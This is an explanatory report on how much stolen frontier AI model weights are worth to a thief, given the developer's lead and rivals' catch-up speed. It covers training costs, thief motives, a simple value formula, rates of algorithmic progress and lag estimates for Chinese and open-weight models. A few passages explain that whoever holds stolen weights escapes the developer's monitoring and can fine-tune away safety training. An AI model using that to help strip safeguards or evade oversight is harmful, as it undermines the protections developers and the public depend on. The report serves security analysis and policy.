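# How the value of stealing frontier AI model weights depends on the developer's lead and its rivals' catch-up speed

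## What model weights are and what a thief would get

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run and change the model without involving the company that built it. A company's weights seem more worth stealing as its lead grows, because a rival two years behind has more to gain from a copy than a rival two months behind. How far that holds depends on what a copy contains and how else the rival could catch up.

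### Training, weights and inference

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass information from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for governments, describes how training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, chosen datasets, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and usually teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

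Inference means running the finished model. When someone asks it to plan a trip, a computer feeds the request through the network and produces an itinerary, without changing the weights. Each request uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that training took.

Once training ends, the weights are a file of numbers that no longer depends on the chips and data used to produce it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, put the size of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) in the terabytes. A copy of the file works as well as the original, so a thief does not have to find the right numbers, which is where nearly all the money went.

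RAND chose to study weights rather than training data or code largely because someone who has the weights doesn't need to reproduce the model from scratch. Reproducing a frontier model takes the computing power, the data and the many algorithmic improvements that the developer used. Someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is much smaller, many more employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

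### What the developer paid

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training a frontier model now requires hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026. Bengio and colleagues give the same order of magnitude for the cost of developing leading closed models.

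"Hundreds of millions" is a loose estimate that could mean anything from 200 million to 900 million. RAND lists the GPT-4 figure under computing power, while the 2026 figure also includes data and engineers, so dividing one by the other would not give an accurate growth rate.

Published training costs probably understate what a thief would save by stealing the weights. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, made this point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that a copy of the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and in practice probably a lot more, because direct training costs leave out the talent and infrastructure a developer needs before it can start. By comparison, RAND put the cost of running a trained model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the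 word fragments a language model processes, about four for every three words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

### What is in the copy

The thief gets the capability first of all. If the model can find flaws in software or write working code, so can the copy.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers ordinarily reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor these requests and block any it objects to. Nevo points out that a thief avoids these controls by running the model on its own machines. Many of the filters that catch harmful requests are separate software around the model, so they aren't in the stolen file.

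Post-training builds other safeguards into the weights themselves. A thief gets these too, but they do not last. Bengio and colleagues describe how people who hold a model's weights can undo its safety training, or fine-tune it (train it a little further) to perform better at a harmful task. Removing a refusal does not give the model knowledge it never had, so developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data before pre-training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its gpt-oss models still fell short of its thresholds for high capability after hostile fine-tuning. A thief can therefore expect to get everything the model is able to do, including what the developer taught it to refuse, but would need to train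 it further to get anything more.

A developer can correct a fault in a closed model for all its users at once, but it cannot recall or update a stolen copy on somebody else's computers.

### What is missing from it

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a good guide to what a thief would and would not get. Most come without the training code or datasets. Someone who downloads Meta's Llama can run and modify it, but cannot repeat its training or see which data went into it. A thief would be in much the same position, or perhaps a slightly worse one, because Meta supplies the code for running Llama and a thief would get no such help from the developer.

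The thief also gets only the model, without the rest of the product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Much of a recent model's usefulness on long tasks comes from scaffolding, which is software separate from the weights that lets the model plan, use tools and keep notes. A competent team could write its own scaffolding, and Nevo calls the missing pieces "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights, though how small they are depends on the thief's staff and know-how.

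The more serious omission is the developer's research. The weights are the product of the developer's methods but do not contain a record of them, so stealing the weights does not give the thief the next model. The developer still has its own copy and its researchers, and can continue its work. A capable thief could improve the stolen model through further fine-tuning, as developers routinely do, without repeating the whole of pre-training, but it would then be advancing at its own speed.

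### Getting there without theft

A rival that wants similar capability has other ways to get it, and these are the substitutes for theft.

A rival can develop a model independently, paying for the chips, data and researchers and waiting for the results. It can also download the best open-weight model and adapt it, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

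The first two are ordinarily lawful, subject to the licence on the downloaded model. The status of distillation is less clear. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique. They object to companies that do it covertly and at scale, through proxies and shared subscriptions, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. RAND goes further and includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack model weights, which makes sense for a security team that has to worry about mimicry as well as copying. But a distiller never holds the weights. It ends up with a different model that imitates the original more or less well, and the difference between the two models is part of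 what makes the weights worth stealing.

### Who would want the weights

RAND sorts attacks into five categories by the resources behind them. The top category covers rare operations by states with dedicated teams and very large budgets. Someone deciding how strong a defence to build needs a scale like that, but the value of the weights depends on what the thief wants to do with them, and a well-funded thief and a poor one may want the same thing.

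One kind of thief is a rival state or developer that is behind and wants parity, which the weights would give it for a while. This case worries people in Washington. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies at the end of September 2026 that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). *AI Security Priorities* describes theft as erasing "potentially years of technological advantage", and Nevo also spoke of years. All three are judgements about what could happen. Whether a theft would erase years of lead depends on how far behind the rivals are.

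A state may instead want one dangerous capability, such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks. Terrorists might want the same thing, and Khanna treats that danger separately, writing that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity as a whole. Who is ahead matters much less when the thief wants such a capability. When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation overtakes it, Nevo said that this was a fair point about competition between countries, but that his main worry was someone using the model to do something terrible, which a better model at the victim company a few months later would not prevent.

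Criminals who want money probably could not profit by renting the stolen model out to the public. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he describes as hastily written, argues that even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A criminal gang presumably lacks them too. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that the public could not previously use and that offers the best performance available for its price. Otherwise, a criminal would have to sell the file to a rival or a hostile state, extort the developer, or use the model for fraud. Nobody has published what such a buyer would pay.

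A thief can have more than one motive. A government that steals weights to help its own AI companies also gets any dangerous capabilities the model has.

### Whether it has happened

No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues found no documented case as of December 2025, though they mention other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Alper reported about nine months later that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights, but "few" may refer only to older leaks. In his letters, Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, which suggests that no public record exists.

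RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These cases show that leaked weights cannot be taken back, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would mount an expensive operation to steal weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred. A thief copies the file, so nothing goes missing. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds operation, which Nevo told Rodriguez was probably the work of a Russian espionage group, began in 2019 and gave the attackers about 14 months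 of undetected access to organisations that included Microsoft and several US government departments. A rival that stole weights to catch up would also have good reason to present the result as its own work.

Distillation, by contrast, leaves traces in the developer's own request logs, and the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that they say have engaged in it. Rivals may have considered both routes and chosen distillation because it is cheaper, but the public record would look the same if one of them had also secretly copied the weights.

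## Why the gain is measured by the time and cost saved

A rival that steals a model could usually have got a similar one by other means, sooner or later. The weights are worth the difference between having them now and doing that instead. The argument that a long lead attracts thieves then goes like this:

1. Stolen weights are worth what they add to the best model the thief could get without stealing.
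2. Without the theft, the rival would reach the same capability later, at some cost.
3. So the thief gains the use of the model during the time it would have waited, plus whatever cost it avoids.
4. The wider the lead, the longer the wait would have been.
5. So a wider lead makes theft pay better.

All of this concerns what the weights are worth to someone who already has them, before the chance of failure and the penalties.

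### Compared with what?

A stolen model should be compared with the best model the thief could otherwise have, because comparing it with no model at all makes any theft look enormously valuable. Banerjee makes this comparison when he argues that frontier weights aren't worth much "on the margin" if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The same weights are worth different amounts to different thieves, since a large AI developer would compare them with its own next model and a criminal group would compare them with the best model it could download. The comparison doesn't apply to extortion, because the ransom depends on what the victim would pay to keep the weights private, and the thief may have no use for the model.

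Nevo made the right comparison when he said, in an August 2024 interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, that theft might give an attacker "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise". He did not say which attacker he meant or how he arrived at his estimate. For a leading Chinese developer, it looks too long. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* cites experts who put the Chinese lag at seven to ten months after the success of DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with a maximum of 14. Nevo's estimate better fits a country with no strong developer, though that country could still download an open-weight model.

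### Whether the rival would get there anyway

The rival only has to match the stolen model, whose capabilities stay fixed while the leader's newer models improve. Even a developer that falls further behind the leader every year will eventually match today's best model, as long as it keeps improving.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes cases in which followers caught up quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), several companies released their own. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully keep up.

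A rival that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model on the day of its release would still need to train it, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Theft would save the rival those three months. A thief that never trains models would otherwise have to wait until somebody else published an equally good one, though waiting would cost it almost nothing.

### Whether a wider lead means a longer wait

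People usually describe a lead by its lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the rival's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. A rival that steals the leader's weights saves the catch-up time.

A rival's lag equals the time it needs to reach the leader's current level only if it improves as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader took four months to gain its last 8 points on a capability index, a pace of 24 points a year. A rival that is four months behind and gains 15 points a year would need 6.4 months to gain the same 8 points.

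The lag is on record, but the catch-up time has to be forecast, and such forecasts can quickly become outdated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China remained six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). General benchmarks don't measure dangerous cyber capability, so Amodei may still have been right. But a thief who in May expected a year's advantage in general capability would have been wrong.

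### A simple model of the time saved

Three quantities are enough to put a value on earlier use:

- G is the gap between the stolen model and the rival's own best model on the day of the theft, in index points.
- s is the catch-up speed, in points per year that the rival gains without theft.
- v is what it is worth to the thief to have a model one point better for one year.

On the day of the theft, the stolen model is G points better than the rival's best model. The rival's own models improve by s points a year, so after t years the advantage is G − st. It reaches zero after G/s years, when the rival would have had an equally good model anyway.

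On a graph, the advantage is a straight line that falls from G to zero over G/s years. The area under the line is a triangle, half its height times its width, or G²/(2s). It measures the extra capability the thief enjoyed and for how long. Multiplying by v gives the value of earlier use:

**value of earlier use = vG²/(2s)**

A realistic starting gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by that much on average since January 2026. The gap would be wider for an unreleased model, and The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the real target.

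A catch-up speed of 15 points a year is close to the frontier's own recent pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the statistical method behind the ECI, found that frontier capability had risen by 0.69 units a year on its scale since April 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and 24 points apart on the ECI, so 0.69 units is about 16 points. Epoch AI reports that open models have kept a roughly constant lag, which suggests that they have been improving at about the same pace.

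The results below are illustrative. They stay in multiples of v because v is unknown, and it would differ from one thief to another.

| Gap (G) | Catch-up speed (s) | Wait without theft | Value of earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 15 points a year | 6.4 months | 2.1v |
| 16 points | 15 points a year | 12.8 months | 8.5v |
| 8 points | 30 points a year | 3.2 months | 1.1v |
| 16 points | 30 points a year | 6.4 months | 4.3v |

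Doubling the gap quadruples the value, because the stolen model is twice as far ahead and stays ahead for twice as long. Doubling the catch-up speed halves the value.

A lead measured only in months can be misleading, because the same delay is worth more when progress is faster. A rival closing an 8-point gap at 15 points a year takes 6.4 months, as does one closing a 16-point gap at 30 points a year, but theft is worth twice as much in the second case. If a rival closes a gap of G points in T years at s points a year, then G = sT and the value of theft is vsT²/2, which is proportional to s for a given T.

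Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If rivals sped up as well, a six-month delay now makes them miss about twice as much progress as it did in 2023. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

Under the formula, Nevo's "years" would require either a large gap or a slow rival. If the rival gains 15 points a year, a two-year wait requires a gap of 30 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). If the gap is only 8 points, the rival would have to be gaining 4 points a year for the wait to last two years.

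A wider lead makes the weights more valuable to steal unless rivals also catch up much faster. If the lead doubles, catch-up speed has to quadruple to cancel the increase in value. Catch-up speed seems to be rising. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that with each successive generation, open models took half as long to match the first closed model of that generation. If the initial lead had been the same in each generation, the value of stealing that first model would have halved each time.

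### Where the model is too simple

The straight line represents steady progress, but rivals improve in jumps, when they finish a new model. If the rival stays where it is for 6.4 months and then matches the stolen model all at once, the thief has the full 8-point advantage for the whole period, worth 4.3v instead of 2.1v. If a rival could close any gap with one three-month training run, doubling the gap would only double the value. The fourfold increase therefore depends on wider gaps taking proportionally longer to close.

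The leader also advances in jumps. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out what it did and close the gap. A thief would gain most just after the company pulls ahead, and the same theft a few months later might save the thief very little time or money.

The model also gives every index point the same value. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps in capability score go with equal multiples of the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By their fitted formula, an AI model 8 ECI points ahead can handle tasks about 3.6 times as long, and one 16 points ahead can handle tasks about 13 times as long. If the value of a theft depends on how much longer those tasks are, doubling the gap from 8 to 16 points could more than quadruple it. A thief who wants one particular dangerous ability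 might gain nothing from extra points below the level at which it appears, but gain a great deal from points just above it.

A single score can also hide differences in the particular skills a thief wants. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A rival could therefore match the leader's overall score and still be well behind in writing software.

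A theft still has value after the rival catches up if the thief used the stolen model in the meantime to speed up its own research or do something irreversible. The formula misses this value because it counts no gain after that day.

The formula also assumes that the possibility of theft doesn't affect the size of the developer's lead. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a lead is worth less to the winner of an AI race if the loser can steal the weights. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so states may race harder. If they do, the size of the lead could change, and therefore the value of the thefts that still succeed.

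### When the avoided cost counts

So far the thief has gained time but saved no money. It has a better model to use while its own models catch up. But in the formula those models keep improving after the theft, so the thief must still be spending as much on research and training as before.

Theft saves a rival money only if the rival cancels spending it would otherwise have made. A criminal group that was never going to train a frontier model saves nothing, however much the stolen model cost to develop. A rival developer could cancel its next training run and use the stolen model instead, but it would still need research to build a successor. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. The final run is the easiest part to cancel, so a thief that keeps developing models might avoid only a small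 share of its costs.

Even a real saving is easy to count twice. Suppose a rival wants to match a $500 million model. It could either spend $500 million now and have its model in three months, or wait a year, when the cost will have fallen to $125 million. Theft saves the rival three months and $500 million if it would have started immediately, or a year and $125 million if it would have waited. Counting the gain as a year and $500 million would combine the delay from one plan with the cost of the other.

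In his interview, Nevo mentions both kinds of saving, hundreds of millions of dollars and possibly years, but doesn't add them together. Adding them would overstate the gain. If theft saved a rival two years, and the price fell fourfold each year, the $500 million cost it avoided would have fallen to about $31 million by the end of those two years.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses the falling price to argue that stolen weights can lose value even while AI products improve. He imagines that developers stop training larger models and improve results by using more computing power for each request. The weights would then be worth only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he estimates falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, the $78 million reported for GPT-4 would shrink to about $1.2 million in three years. The thief would also still have to pay the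 large cost of running the model.

### How fast reproduction gets cheaper

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons why the cost of reaching a given capability falls: a dollar buys more computing power as chips improve, and better methods need less computing power to reach the same result. Ord's fourfold annual fall combines the two. At that rate, matching the capability of a model that cost $500 million would cost $315 million after four months and $125 million after twelve.

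Most other estimates cover only improvements in methods. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress, though much of the progress may come from better training data. The usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which found that the computing power needed for a given result in pre-training fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold in 2025, with results ranging from no fall at all to fiftyfold depending on which family of models they used for calibration. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computing power.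 The median line fell sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gave the sixtyfold of the title. MIRI expected twentyfold for the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of these estimates, gave a best guess of tenfold.

The table applies each rate to a $500 million model, as if the whole bill fell at that rate.

| Estimate | What falls in price | Fall per year | Range | After 4 months | After 12 months |
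|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Computing power for pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | $347m | $167m |
| Ord | Training cost, including cheaper chips | 4× | None given | $315m | $125m |
| Ho and colleagues | Computing power for training | 6× | 1–50× | $275m | $83m |
| Epoch AI | Computing power for all training | 10× | 2–50× | $232m | $50m |
| MIRI | Computing power to catch up | 20× | 2–200× | $184m | $25m |

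The highest figure is about twice the lowest after four months and nearly seven times the lowest after a year. How much money a theft saves is therefore least certain for the rivals furthest behind.

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives the published range as threefold to sixtyfold, and even that may be too narrow. Epoch AI warns that developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and that a trend drawn from only a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that rate held for a year, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million, but it is more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient.

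Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, thought that a sixteenfold to twenty-sixfold fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score seemed reasonable, or slightly high. But he considered MIRI's figures an overestimate of true catch-up progress. Developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, and a rival with such a model hasn't fully reproduced the original.

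The lower estimates are only loosely comparable because they were made in different ways. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between threefold and fourfold a year. One measures the computing power needed to reach a set level of performance, another is a guess by Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold, but he holds model size and training data fixed, and a rival could change both.

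The fall may also be slower for a rival with little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design in the smallest comparison, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much computing power. A rival that trains small models would therefore miss part of the improvement. But the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the conclusions about large models rest on a long extrapolation.

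The higher estimates are probably more relevant to a rival copying what the leader has already done, because they include savings from distillation, which is mostly available only to followers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a tenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

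When a model takes less computing power to develop, the total cost falls by a smaller factor, because the developer also pays for staff and data. If half of the $500 million went on computing power and nothing else got cheaper, a tenfold fall in computing needs over a year would still leave a cost of $275 million. Ord's fourfold rate looks slow for computing power alone but may be too fast for the full cost of developing a model.

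### When a wider lead saves less money

The longer a rival would otherwise have to wait for a matching model, the more it gains from using stolen weights early, but the less it saves on training, because training costs fall over time. For example, two rivals might be 8 and 16 points behind a model that cost $500 million to train, with each gaining 15 points a year. If the cost of training a matching model falls fourfold a year, and each rival would have trained one when it caught up, theft saves the nearer rival about $239 million and the further one about $114 million.

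The rival that is further behind gains 6.4v more from earlier use than the closer rival, but $125 million less from avoided cost. Theft is therefore worth more to it only if v, the value of having a model one point better for a year, is more than about $20 million. A government that planned to use the model throughout its economy or armed forces would probably put v far higher. A small company that mainly wanted to avoid a training bill might put it below $20 million, in which case the weights would be worth more to the company if it were only slightly behind.

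## How far behind rivals are

Most published estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones. These estimates measure the lag, but a thief gains the time it would otherwise need to catch up, which nobody can measure until that time has passed.

### Lag and catch-up time

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same benchmark scores, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek's lag in January 2025 was 4.3 months, which anyone could calculate from the release dates. The same interval was its catch-up time as of September 2024, when a thief could only have guessed it. Somebody who stole o1-preview on the day it came out would have gained 4.3 months over waiting for R1.

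The most recent lag between closed and open-weight models can be a poor guide to the next one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a tracker kept by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. For each major open-weight model, he counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed index. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024, and R1 was 130 days behind. A thief who assumed in September 2024 that the next open model would follow as quickly as Llama had would have expected to gain a little over two months, about half the true figure.

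Even the 4.3-month gap depends on what counts as a match. SemiAnalysis combined several benchmarks from that period into one score, and open models did not match o1-preview on it until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

scaling01 estimated both quantities for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score was 155.5, about level with American models from 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. For the catch-up time, scaling01 fitted trend lines to past scores and extended them to 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. Moonshot's own trend line gets there in late December 2026, and the line for the best Chinese models as a group gets there in March 2027.

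scaling01 reports those dates as 8.6 and 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Someone who stole the model in April would have gained the full 8.6 or 11 months, but a theft on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3 would have gained 5.3 or 7.7 months, because three months had already passed.

### The main estimates

The most careful estimates come from Epoch AI and two government bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how far open models trail in cybersecurity. Barry later estimated the same gap for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

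| Source | Who is behind | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, since 2023 | ECI | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| The Decoder, on UK AISI | Open-weight models, before Kimi K3 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
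| Barry | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | A cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's averages for Chinese and open-weight models differ partly because they cover different periods. Until mid-2024, Meta made the strongest open models, and Chinese developers were further behind. Since then, the best open models have mostly been Chinese, so the two measurements now cover nearly the same companies.

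CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, then gives model i a capability θᵢ and task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then plots capability against release date. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and every additional 200 points of capability triples the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. The American model closest to V4 Pro in capability was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

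DeepSeek's own results showed a smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included two whose questions are not public. On one of these, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On the other, which involves rewriting software in a new programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. They were much closer on GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public set of science questions, at 90% and 96%.

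The eight-month estimate may be imprecise. CAISI gives its five fields equal weight, so a single cyber benchmark counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined. V4 Pro did badly on the cyber benchmark and nearly perfectly on the mathematics ones. CAISI also estimated the cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It capped the number of tokens a model could use on long tasks, which may lower the score of a model that could succeed with more attempts. Its formula also treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, whereas the ECI estimates this for each benchmark.

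The ECI nevertheless places the best Chinese models of that month at almost the same level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in the same week as V4 Pro, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6, just above GPT-5's 150.0. CAISI and Epoch AI largely agree on how good these models were, but differ more on how many months behind that puts them.

### Why eight points can be four months

Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, but at the frontier's recent pace of roughly 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points would take between six and seven months. Epoch compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

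Part of the explanation is that the frontier moves in steps. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6 from Epoch AI. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, with 153.5. Counting from that release gives a lag of 5.1 months, but Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points higher than Kimi K2.6. A straight line from GPT-5 in August to Gemini 3 Pro in November passes 151.6 in late September, which gives a lag of 6.8 months. Counting from GPT-5, the last record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beat, gives 8.4 months.

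The gap in points depends on the newest American model. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4, which was 7.8 points higher. At 14 points a year, that gap equals 6.6 months, close to the 6.8 months from the straight line.

None of these counts is as low as four months. The count that put Kimi K2.6 5.1 months behind put Kimi K2.5, from January, 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's average may treat a slightly lower score as a match, and the scores are uncertain enough to allow that, since the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. An estimate of what a theft would save should probably start from the 8 points and the rival's speed instead of the four months.

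### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, most clearly for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Using that company's index, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Raschka's tracker gives 95 days (about three months) on an older, fixed index, and the preliminary ECI score gives about five months.

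scaling01 trusts the ECI most. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with tools. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general ability. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was narrower still. It had 24 for vision and agent tasks, and none for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

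Kimi K3's results also varied widely by skill. The Decoder reports that it came first in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that visitors see. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

Many thieves care more about a model's cyber skills than its skill with websites. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

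The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable American models. The institutes ran the American models with their external safeguards switched off, which is roughly how a thief would run them. The institutes call the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from a single benchmark.

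Training for the test also distorts the comparison, and the difference between results on public and private questions gives some idea of how much. The lag can be measured as the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given benchmark score and the first open model to do so. Based on about 110 such measurements from 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks as of spring 2026, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers of open models may leave benchmark questions in their training data or train on very similar tasks. If so, the lag in ordinary work could be longer than even the lag on private benchmarks, because developers can also practise the kinds of task that private benchmarks use.

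But the private figure may be too high for other reasons. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems, and closed models had more exposure to questions from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, so closed models may have reached some scores early. The first model to reach a score has also usually had some luck, and closed developers tend to get more models tested, which gives them more chances to be lucky.

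The measured gap also varies by field, even when the test questions aren't secret. In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics, against 92% for GPT-5, but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are easy to train on in bulk, which may be why the lag looks shortest in mathematics.

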